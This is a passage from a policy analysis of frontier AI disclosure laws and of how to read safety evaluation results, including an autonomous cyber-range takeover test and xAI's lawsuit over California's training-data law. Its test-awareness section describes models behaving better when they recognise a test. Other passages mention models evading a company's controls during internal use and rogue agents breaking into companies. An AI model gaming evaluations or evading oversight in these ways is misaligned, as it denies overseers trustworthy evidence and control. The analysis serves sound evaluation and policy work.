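That summary belongs to a transparency report, which the developer must publish before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer above the compute threshold lists basic facts such as languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of four things:

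1. their assessments of catastrophic risk;
2. the results of those assessments;
3. the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
4. other steps they took under the framework.

Developers can put all this in a system card. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a developer may report that no outsider took part. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the lack of a strong requirement for third-party verification. Developers also don't have to publish the number of tests, the scores or samples of the model's answers, as long as they summarise the results. A sentence such as "the model did not reach our threshold for biological risk" might be enough.

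Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public report with the EU's disclosures to regulators. The contrast is mostly right, although EU developers may also have to publish summaries.

### Models that the company uses internally

Large developers in California also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models they use themselves. A company might use its strongest model in-house for months to write code or run experiments, and the model could evade the company's controls during that time. A transparency report would come too late, because it is due only when the company makes the model available to others.

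The developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. Only officials with a specific need can read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them under California's public records law. The main weakness is that the statute doesn't set a minimum number of assessments. The framework must describe how the developer assesses internal risks, but a company can still report little by doing few assessments.

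### New York and Illinois

New York's law requires the same framework and transparency report as California's and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under the law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Those rules might set more detailed requirements for reports, which would matter more in practice than any difference between the two statutes.

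The office will also assess large developers and publish reports every year, according to MLex's *New York governor signs AI transparency legislation into law* (2025). Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, while California normally allows 15 days from discovery.

Illinois closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its main addition is a yearly audit. Large developers must hire an independent third party to check whether they have complied (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

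An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework and whether the published summary matched the results. This is different from retesting the model, and a yearly audit may take place long after a particular launch. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The framework duty also starts then, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

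### China's prescribed tests

Chinese developers have much less freedom in how they test. GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard for the security assessments they file before launch, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it when they review filings.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, and also terrorism, violence and pornography. The second covers discrimination. The other three cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers. The company writes the questions itself, but it has to meet these figures:

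| What the company checks | Sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | At least 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
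| Questions the model should answer | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three-quarters of them on the first two groups.

A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It may answer only 15 of 300 questions that it ought to refuse, which is a stricter limit. The requirement in the last row of the table stops developers from passing by making a model refuse everything sensitive. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the model has to discuss them in an approved way.

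The company files its assessment with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials also test models themselves. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that officials were questioning models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee at one AI company said that their company had failed its first review for unclear reasons and that the process had taken months.

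The fixed pass rates make China's tests easier to compare than those in Europe or California. But none of the 31 risks specifically covers a model helping to build a biological weapon, hacking a network or escaping human control. The standard mostly tests the content a model generates, whereas the European and American rules for the most capable models mostly concern what a model could enable someone to do.

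### What the US government receives

American federal officials rely on agreements with developers that give them access to the models themselves. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

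CAISI evaluates models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and some work can happen in classified facilities. The announcement doesn't give the results or list the models.

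In June President Trump added a second arrangement through Executive Order 14409. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies create a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It also points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

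The scheme is voluntary, and officials have no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House completed its framework for the hacking tests in August, a few weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems. The White House didn't publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public therefore can't tell in detail what the government tests for or how a model passes.

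President Biden's order, since revoked, required developers of the largest models to give the government the results of their own red teaming. The 2026 arrangements are voluntary, but they let officials run their own tests, which probably provide better evidence than a company's own account. If a company declines to take part, the federal government may have only the documents that company has made public.

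Some American developers also give unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute. The Trump administration had asked them to stop but reversed that request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a report in the *Telegraph*.

### The regimes compared

| | EU, systemic-risk models | California, New York and Illinois | China | US federal arrangements |
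|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers tested | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and any other systemic risk | Weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight | 31 risks, mainly about content | National security risks, especially hacking |
| Who chooses the tests | The developer, within the Code's rules | The developer | The state sets categories, sample sizes and pass rates; the developer writes the questions | Government agencies |
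| What others receive | Full results for the AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public | Summaries for the public; confidential summaries on internal use for the state | Full assessment and test questions for the regulator | Access to the model for officials; usually no published results |
| Whether a bad result stops release | Yes, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable | Only if the developer's own framework rules out release | Yes, the company can't complete its filing | No, but the developer may agree to wait |

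These regimes don't cover many everyday faults. A hospital may not learn from these reports how often a model gives wrong medical advice, and an employer may not learn whether it is biased in hiring. The federal bill H.R. 8094 would require disclosures in both areas.

### Why before release?

Before launch, a developer can retrain a model, add filters, offer the model only to vetted customers or decide not to release it. These options become harder once other companies have built products on the model. If the developer has published the weights, it can't take them back, just as LAION couldn't delete other people's copies of its dataset.

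Early results also help people outside the company prepare. A model that is good at breaking into software is usually good at finding the flaws that need fixing, so a power company with early access could repair its systems before criminals get the same tool. A developer that writes down what it considers too dangerous before seeing the results will also find it harder to relax that standard later.

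*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, predicts that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its release. It describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while enabling public bodies to check the companies' claims. But the state may see the summary for a particular launch on the same day as everyone else, which would make it hard to check the claims before release.

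Suppose the company behind Tern trains a third model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for California's law to apply. It plans to release the model everywhere on the same Monday. Ten days before the release, its red team finds that the model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help.

In the EU, the company must decide whether this makes the risk unacceptable. If so, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold it back. If the company decides its existing safeguards are good enough, it can release the model, and the AI Office may not receive the full results until three weeks after release. The Commission could then seek to have the model restricted or withdrawn.

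In California, the company must follow its framework and publish a summary by Monday. If it keeps the model for its own engineers, the public gets no report, and the state learns of the risk from the next summary on internal use. If the company gave officials in Washington access, they may have found the same ability weeks earlier, and they could ask the company to wait.

In China, the discovery wouldn't affect the model's score on the standard's tests. But if the model answered 20 of the 300 questions it should refuse, it would fail, and the company would have to fix that before it could offer the service to the public.

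## What makes a published test result informative?

Suppose a developer publishes the sentence "our model solved 30% of hacking tasks, which is below our danger line of 40%". The sentence could be true and still leave readers unable to tell whether the model is dangerous. To interpret the score, they need to know:

- which version of the model the developer tested;
- what tools the model had, and how much time, computing power and how many attempts;
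- whether the safeguards were on or off;
- how many tasks the test contained;
- how well skilled people do on the same tasks;
- who chose the test and who ran it;
- what result would have counted as dangerous, and whether the developer decided that beforehand.

### Thirty per cent of how many tasks?

Suppose the test had 40 tasks and the model solved 12. Those tasks are a sample of all the hacking tasks the developer could have set, and another 40 of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, a common formula is:

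p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model solves 12 of 40 tasks, its score is 30% with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 16% to 44%. That interval includes the danger line of 40%, so the developer hasn't ruled out that the model is above it. If the model had solved 120 of 400 tasks, the score would still be 30%, but the interval would run from about 25.5% to 34.5%, and the developer could be fairly confident that the model was below the line.

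The interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks, so ten times as many tasks make it only about a third as wide. To rule out 40% after a score of 30%, the developer needs slightly more than 80 tasks. That is easy with multiple-choice questions but very expensive with simulated computer networks, which can take months to build. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If 30 of the 40 tasks depend on the same trick, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

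A test result is also more informative if it includes the number of attempts. If a model solves a task on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of solving the task at least once in ten tries. A developer could truthfully report either figure. The 97% figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 30% figure when the first failure sets off an alarm. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of an OpenAI model, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges "at least once". Readers need the number of attempts to judge how impressive that is.

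### Questions the model has already seen

A larger test doesn't help if the model trained on the questions. Suppose a medical test has 500 questions and 100 of them were in the training data. The model answers 95 of those 100 correctly, and 220 of the other 400:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55% = 63%

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 63% on a test, but some of the questions were in the model's training data, and it would probably score about 55% on new questions of the same kind. A hospital comparing reported scores would wrongly choose it over a rival that scored 60% without having trained on any of the questions. This problem, called train-test overlap, can also distort safety results in either direction. A model that has seen the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is, while a model trained to refuse the exact requests in a safety test looks safer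 than it is.

Readers therefore need disclosure about both the training data and the testing. If they see only the score, they will believe the 63%. A list of data sources alone may show that the developer copied a website containing the test, but not how much this helped the model. If the developer reports separate scores for the seen and unseen questions, readers can use the 55% from the unseen ones.

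The size of the overlap is useful even by itself. If readers know that 100 of the 500 questions were in the training data, they can calculate the lowest possible score on the other 400 by assuming the model got all 100 seen questions right. A model that scored 63% overall would then have 215 correct answers out of 400, or about 54%. If the model did at least as well on the seen questions as on the unseen ones, its score on the unseen ones is between 54% and 63%.

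Overlap is usually harder to measure than in this example, because a question may appear in the training data in translation, or in a forum post that discusses the answer, and developers have to decide whether such cases count as overlap. Old, widely copied questions may also be easier than the rest, in which case memorisation explains only part of the gap between 95% and 55%. Developers should therefore publish their method along with the figure.

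Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked what developers had published about the overlap between training and test data for 30 models. They found adequate information for only nine. The developers of four had released the training data under open licences, so anyone could measure the overlap. The developers of the other five had published overlap statistics and a method. After contacting developers, the researchers obtained new information about three more models. They recommended that developers publish overlap statistics, the training data or both whenever they report results on a public test.

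The largest companies had not adopted this recommendation a year later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed overlap. The two studies covered different models and applied different standards, so this doesn't prove that reporting had become worse.

Some test designers keep their questions secret so that models are less likely to be trained on them. But this makes it harder for readers to judge whether the questions measure anything important.

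### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Number of criteria | Examples of what a report should include |
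|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would indicate it, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, who or what marked the answers, and how well human markers agreed |
| Elicitation, meaning how testers tried to get the model's best performance | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards in use and the techniques tried |
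| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the number of runs, and the uncertainty |
| Comparison | 5 | How people scored and who they were, or why the developer made no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would disprove it, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any disagreements |

A report can fully satisfy, partly satisfy or fail each criterion. For example, a developer partly satisfies the criterion on danger lines by stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. To satisfy it fully, the developer must also give the relevant score ranges, justify them, and state whether it chose them before running the test.

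McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. Answering these questions is much easier than giving useful help in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. A score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has that skill, so the developer needs to run harder tests.

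Publishing every detail could help someone build a weapon. STREAM therefore lets developers omit sensitive information if they give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Its criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy all 28 with a badly designed test, though expert readers would then have enough information to notice.

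*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counts 23 criteria, presumably because some of the 28 are alternatives to each other. For 16 of them, at least one report satisfied the criterion partly or fully. No report satisfied any of the other seven, even in part. None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how the testers elicited the model's best performance, or a concrete statement of what would disprove the developer's conclusions.

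Individual tests did worse than this combined total. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's satisfied 11 of 23, and Google's 5 of 19. The companies also left out different information. For one virology test, only Google reported the statistical uncertainty, and only OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores.

OpenAI's results on that virology test show how much a small change in format can matter. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI published its report before SecureBio made this recommendation, but it could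 still have warned readers that the easier version might hide progress.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with humans. This showed that the new model was better, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues compared its scores with those of human experts, the model was ahead on three tests, and any difference on the other three could have been due to chance. Even this comparison needs care, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

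Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers couldn't tell whether the test measured memory for facts or the ability to plan. With 33 questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

The three companies were probably better than average at the time, since the researchers deliberately chose detailed reports. All three reports came out before STREAM, so they can't show whether the standard has improved anything. The researchers had also helped write the standard they applied, although they sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalising them.

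### Zero Energy

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, without human help. AISI had planted a way in on earlier ranges but not on this one, which it had designed to be secure.

The models began on a computer with access to the network but with no login details for its Windows systems. Their only goal, set by AISI, was to obtain the scrambled password of the chief administrator of the research department's systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

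A headline about a perfect score would leave out a good deal. AISI published a long list of conditions, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, summarises. They affect the meaning of the result in different ways:

| Condition | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | The result concerns what the models can do, and an ordinary customer may not be able to make them do it |
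| Software protected individual machines, but no person or AI responded to attacks | A real security team would have had hours to notice and stop the intruder |
| A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network | The models could skip the first stage of the attack, so the result is weaker evidence about breaking in from outside |
| AISI turned off some Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets | Stealing passwords may have been easier than on a fully protected network |
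| The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | The models could have used flaws that Microsoft has since fixed |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Most companies' networks have different defences and different weaknesses |
| The models worked without human help | A skilled attacker working with the model might do better |

GPT-6.2 Astra could reliably take over one small, fairly well-protected Windows network when its safeguards were off, no one was actively defending the network, and it could already reach the machines inside. This is still alarming, because AISI's earlier test networks had neither defensive tools nor active defenders, and AISI had reported only in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

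Twelve successes in twelve runs are also consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, the bottom of the 95% interval. (This figure comes from an exact calculation because the formula given earlier doesn't work for perfect scores.) More runs would narrow the interval, but they would all be attacks on the same network, so the sample size for predicting what the model would do to other networks would still be one.

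The result depended heavily on how many tokens AISI let the models use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 70 million, at least half of the 12 successes would have become failures. Readers therefore need to know the token limit when a developer reports that its model failed a test. A limit that seems generous now may be far below what an attacker can afford a year later.

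The exact version of a model can matter too. On AISI's weakly defended network, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version was probably better, because it also solved an industrial control range that no model had solved before. But the difference in success rates is weak evidence on its own. If both versions succeeded 45% of the time, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, so results for the version that customers use might also differ slightly.

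Another evaluator's test can give a quite different impression of the same model. On Irregular's FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones. Sol's higher score on the hard challenges suggests that the labels don't match the challenges' difficulty for that model, or that the groups are too small for precise comparisons. A company could quote the elite score to reassure the public or AISI's result to impress military customers.

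A danger threshold set in advance limits this freedom. OpenAI had already defined two ways for a model to reach a "Critical" level of cyber capability. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is fairly direct evidence about the second, since AISI gave the models only a goal and they devised their own techniques. It is much weaker evidence about the first, because the network was simulated. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Readers could dispute whether the target was well protected, given the faulty router and the lack of active defenders, but they can judge this for themselves because the threshold and the test conditions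 are public.

### Can tests show that a model is safe?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) argues that evaluations alone can't establish that a foundation model is safe. The institute, a British research body, reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society. One reason it gives is that AI developers lack the well-developed theories that aerospace engineers use to judge how far a safety test applies to other conditions. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore behave badly on questions the test didn't include.

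The product also changes after the test. A downstream developer may fine-tune the model, which can override its safety features, or connect it to tools that the original testers never considered. Safety also depends on the users. A chatbot that gives slightly unreliable medical information could be harmless to a doctor who checks it and dangerous to a patient who doesn't. And developers can make their models look better by choosing favourable tests or training on the test questions.

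Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Artificial scenarios often contain clues, such as an implausible company or an oddly convenient chance to misbehave. A model rewarded in training for behaving well in such scenarios might behave better in them than in ordinary use, even if nobody intended this. Volkswagen did something similar on purpose when it programmed diesel cars to pollute less during official emissions tests than on the road. A larger test wouldn't solve the problem, because every question might contain the same clues. Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, and compare its behaviour in artificial and realistic settings. A report is more informative if it states whether testers made these checks and what they found.

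The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends combining evaluations with codes of practice, incident reports and monitoring after release. At the time, it considered evaluations most useful for exploring risks and informing policy, then for investigating a particular model or company, and least ready to serve as a condition for releasing a model. Governments haven't entirely followed this ranking. China already requires companies to meet fixed pass rates before launch, and the EU's Code of Practice makes test results part of the release decision.

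The objection also applies more strongly to reassuring results than to alarming ones. One success proves that a model can do something under the stated conditions, without any theory of how models work. A failure proves much less, because a better tool, a larger budget or a different prompt might have changed the outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy don't prove that it could never take over such a network. Tests are therefore better at disproving a claim of safety than at confirming one, and a developer that calls its model safe needs other evidence too, such as proof that its safeguards work.

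Incident reports can supply some of that evidence and also expose bad tests. If a model scored below the danger threshold for hacking and criminals then used it to break into several companies, investigators could compare the attacks with the original test. They might find that the testers gave up too early, or that the tasks didn't resemble real attacks. They could do this only if the developer had recorded the test conditions as well as the score.

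## Who gets to see the information, and what may be kept secret?

Investigators can compare a real attack with a developer's original tests only if they can see the records. Their access depends partly on who they are, because most disclosure laws let some readers see more of the information than others.

### One number, six readers

The imaginary successor to Tern has 200 billion parameters. Its developer records that number on the EU's Model Documentation Form, but few people can see it:

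| Reader | What the reader can find out | How |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office | 2.0 × 10^11 | By sending the developer a request |
| A national authority in the EU | Between 100 billion and 500 billion | Through the AI Office |
| A downstream developer | Between 100 billion and 500 billion | From the developer, which supplies the range without waiting for a request |
| A member of the public in the EU | Nothing | The public training summary doesn't cover parameters |
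| A member of the public in California | Nothing | Neither AB 2013 nor SB 53 requires the number |
| Anyone, if the developer publishes the weights | The exact number | By downloading the model and counting |

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items strictly necessary at the time, so the AI Office can't collect every company's form in case it needs one later. A national authority would usually need the information to check a high-risk product, such as hiring software, that one company has built on another's model. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials who receive the information to protect it from hackers and respect trade secrets. Developers must keep each version of the form until ten years after the model goes on the market, so an official investigating an old model can still ask for it.

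Businesses sometimes get information that regulators don't. Downstream developers learn what hardware and software they need to run the model, but the form doesn't give that information to either kind of regulator. The Code seems to match each item to the readers who would use it, which is sensible. The weakness is that officials need a reason to request information, so evidence of a problem nobody suspects may stay in the developer's files.

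### Objections to disclosure

Opponents of disclosure laws say the laws give away trade secrets, help attackers and rival states, force companies to speak, and cost small firms too much. Reporting confidentially to a regulator addresses some of these objections much better than others.

A developer that finds an unusually good source of data has an advantage only until its competitors find the same source. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses legal data as an example in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Many developers take rulings from court websites, but one that also uses less obvious sources may train a better model. xAI argues that its data-cleaning methods and the size of its datasets are valuable for the same reason.

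This objection is stronger when the disclosure is more detailed. A competitor would learn very little from "licensed news articles" but might learn a lot from the name of an obscure archive. The objection mainly concerns publication. The AI Office doesn't train models that compete with xAI's, so a secret keeps nearly all its value after officials learn it. The remaining risks are leaks, hacking and officials who later work for a competitor.

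Disclosure can also help attackers, as *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed. Some image datasets are lists of links, and some of the linked domains have expired. For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The EU's list of scraped domains creates less of this risk, because it covers the sites that supplied the most data, and large sites seldom let their domains expire. Detailed test reports can be more dangerous if they explain how testers got past a model's safeguards. A full training recipe could save a rival state's engineers months of experiments, but none of the public forms requires one.

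A regulator's files can also be stolen, and a foreign intelligence service would probably try hard to steal a single archive describing the weaknesses of every leading model. This is some reason not to give a regulator at least the most dangerous details, though officials could read those at the company's office without taking a copy. Officials do need to know about a danger to prepare for it.

Confidentiality doesn't reduce the work of reporting for small firms, and may add to it, since regulators usually want more detail than the public does. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, an article for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2025) argued against AB 412 partly on the ground that it threatened small developers. Legislators can answer this objection by setting a size threshold or offering help, and H.R. 8094 does some of each. According to the text from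 the U.S. House of Representatives, the FTC would have to publish sample guidance and a template for small businesses and those less than a year old. It would also give them three months without penalties once the law covered them, and send a technically proficient adviser to meet them several times.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that California's AB 2013 has no size threshold. Two people who fine-tune a model and offer it to the public must cover the same twelve topics as Google. That might take them an afternoon if they kept good records, and much longer if they didn't.

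In the United States, companies can also object that the First Amendment protects their freedom to stay silent. Courts apply tests of different strictness to laws that compel speech:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason and a law that closely fits it. Most laws fail.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which often applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
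- The easiest test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case. It covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service.

Defenders of disclosure reply that governments have required factual statements about products for decades. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit supporting California in court, compares AB 2013 to a rule requiring ingredient labels.

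The free speech objection is weaker against rules that require reports to a regulator. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge in xAI's case distinguished laws that make a company address the public from laws that make it report to the government. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to the first kind, unless the speech is commercial. In 2024, however, an appeals court also applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report their moderation policies to the state's attorney general. That law made the reports public, so the case is a poor guide to confidential ones.

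### What developers may redact

SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The state must also leave trade secrets out of its own public reports. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, says these provisions make the law harder to challenge as a seizure of property, although they may also reduce transparency.

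H.R. 8094 also requires developers to justify redactions, but protecting trade secrets isn't a permitted reason. The clause that allows redactions "to comply with any Federal law" probably wouldn't cover them, because federal trade secret law protects owners against theft but doesn't forbid them to publish their own secrets.

Under the bill, the FTC could also protect trade secrets by letting developers submit "sensitive" information, which might include a list of data suppliers, without publishing it. SB 53 instead lets the developer make the first decision about what to withhold from the public.

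H.R. 8094 would let developers redact information for security reasons from what they submit to the FTC as well as from what they publish, and the bill doesn't require them to keep an unredacted copy. If a company removed a test result on these grounds, the FTC would see only a short justification and would have to use its other powers to get the result. The EU's Code is much stricter, allowing almost no redactions in the Model Report.

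Explaining a redaction is still more useful than leaving the information out without comment. If a summary reads "source of 300 billion tokens removed to protect a trade secret", a journalist knows that the source exists and roughly how important it is. She can't tell whether it really is a trade secret, so someone with access to the unredacted summary has to be able to check.

AB 2013 has no explicit exemption for trade secrets, according to The Fashion Law. This omission is central to xAI's lawsuit.

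### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published a short description of its training data that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI until the case ended. It made three constitutional claims.

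xAI's first argument concerned property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. xAI argued that the essence of a trade secret is the right to exclude others, so forced publication destroys it. AB 2013 provides no compensation and no way to mark information as confidential. xAI also said that it had begun investing in early 2023, before the bill existed, and couldn't have expected to lose its secrets.

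*Monsanto* helps xAI less than this suggests. In that case, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret data about its pesticides. The court held that disclosure could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data between 1972 and 1978, when federal law guaranteed confidentiality. It found no taking for data submitted after Congress changed the law, because by then Monsanto knew the terms. By analogy, xAI has a better claim for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which it released before Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, than for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which it released in 2025.

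xAI asked for strict scrutiny of the law on free speech grounds. It argued that the law dictates the content of what developers say, and that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence favour certain viewpoints. It also argued that consumers care how well a model performs, which they can learn from model cards, and that only competitors would benefit from a list of datasets.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because readers can't fully trust a model's scores without knowing whether the test questions were in its training data. Researchers supporting the state similarly warned that undisclosed training data can conceal contaminated benchmarks, personal information and illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

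xAI's final claim was that the law is too vague. AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI said it couldn't tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages.

California replied that the law requires only general, factual information about a product, and that xAI hadn't identified any trade secret it would have to reveal. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes Attorney General Bonta calling the disclosures "classic commercial speech".

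Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He agreed that xAI was entitled to sue, since it didn't want to disclose anything more and the state hadn't ruled out enforcement. But he found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win on any of its claims.

Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" on the property issue. xAI had explained why unusual datasets could be valuable without alleging that its own were unusual, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so xAI may do better with specific evidence. Providing that evidence could mean revealing what the company wants to keep secret, but courts often let parties file such evidence under seal.

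xAI came closest on speech. Bernal decided that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought it strained credulity to claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. But he had too little evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim, according to PPC Land. On vagueness, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without any apparent difficulty.

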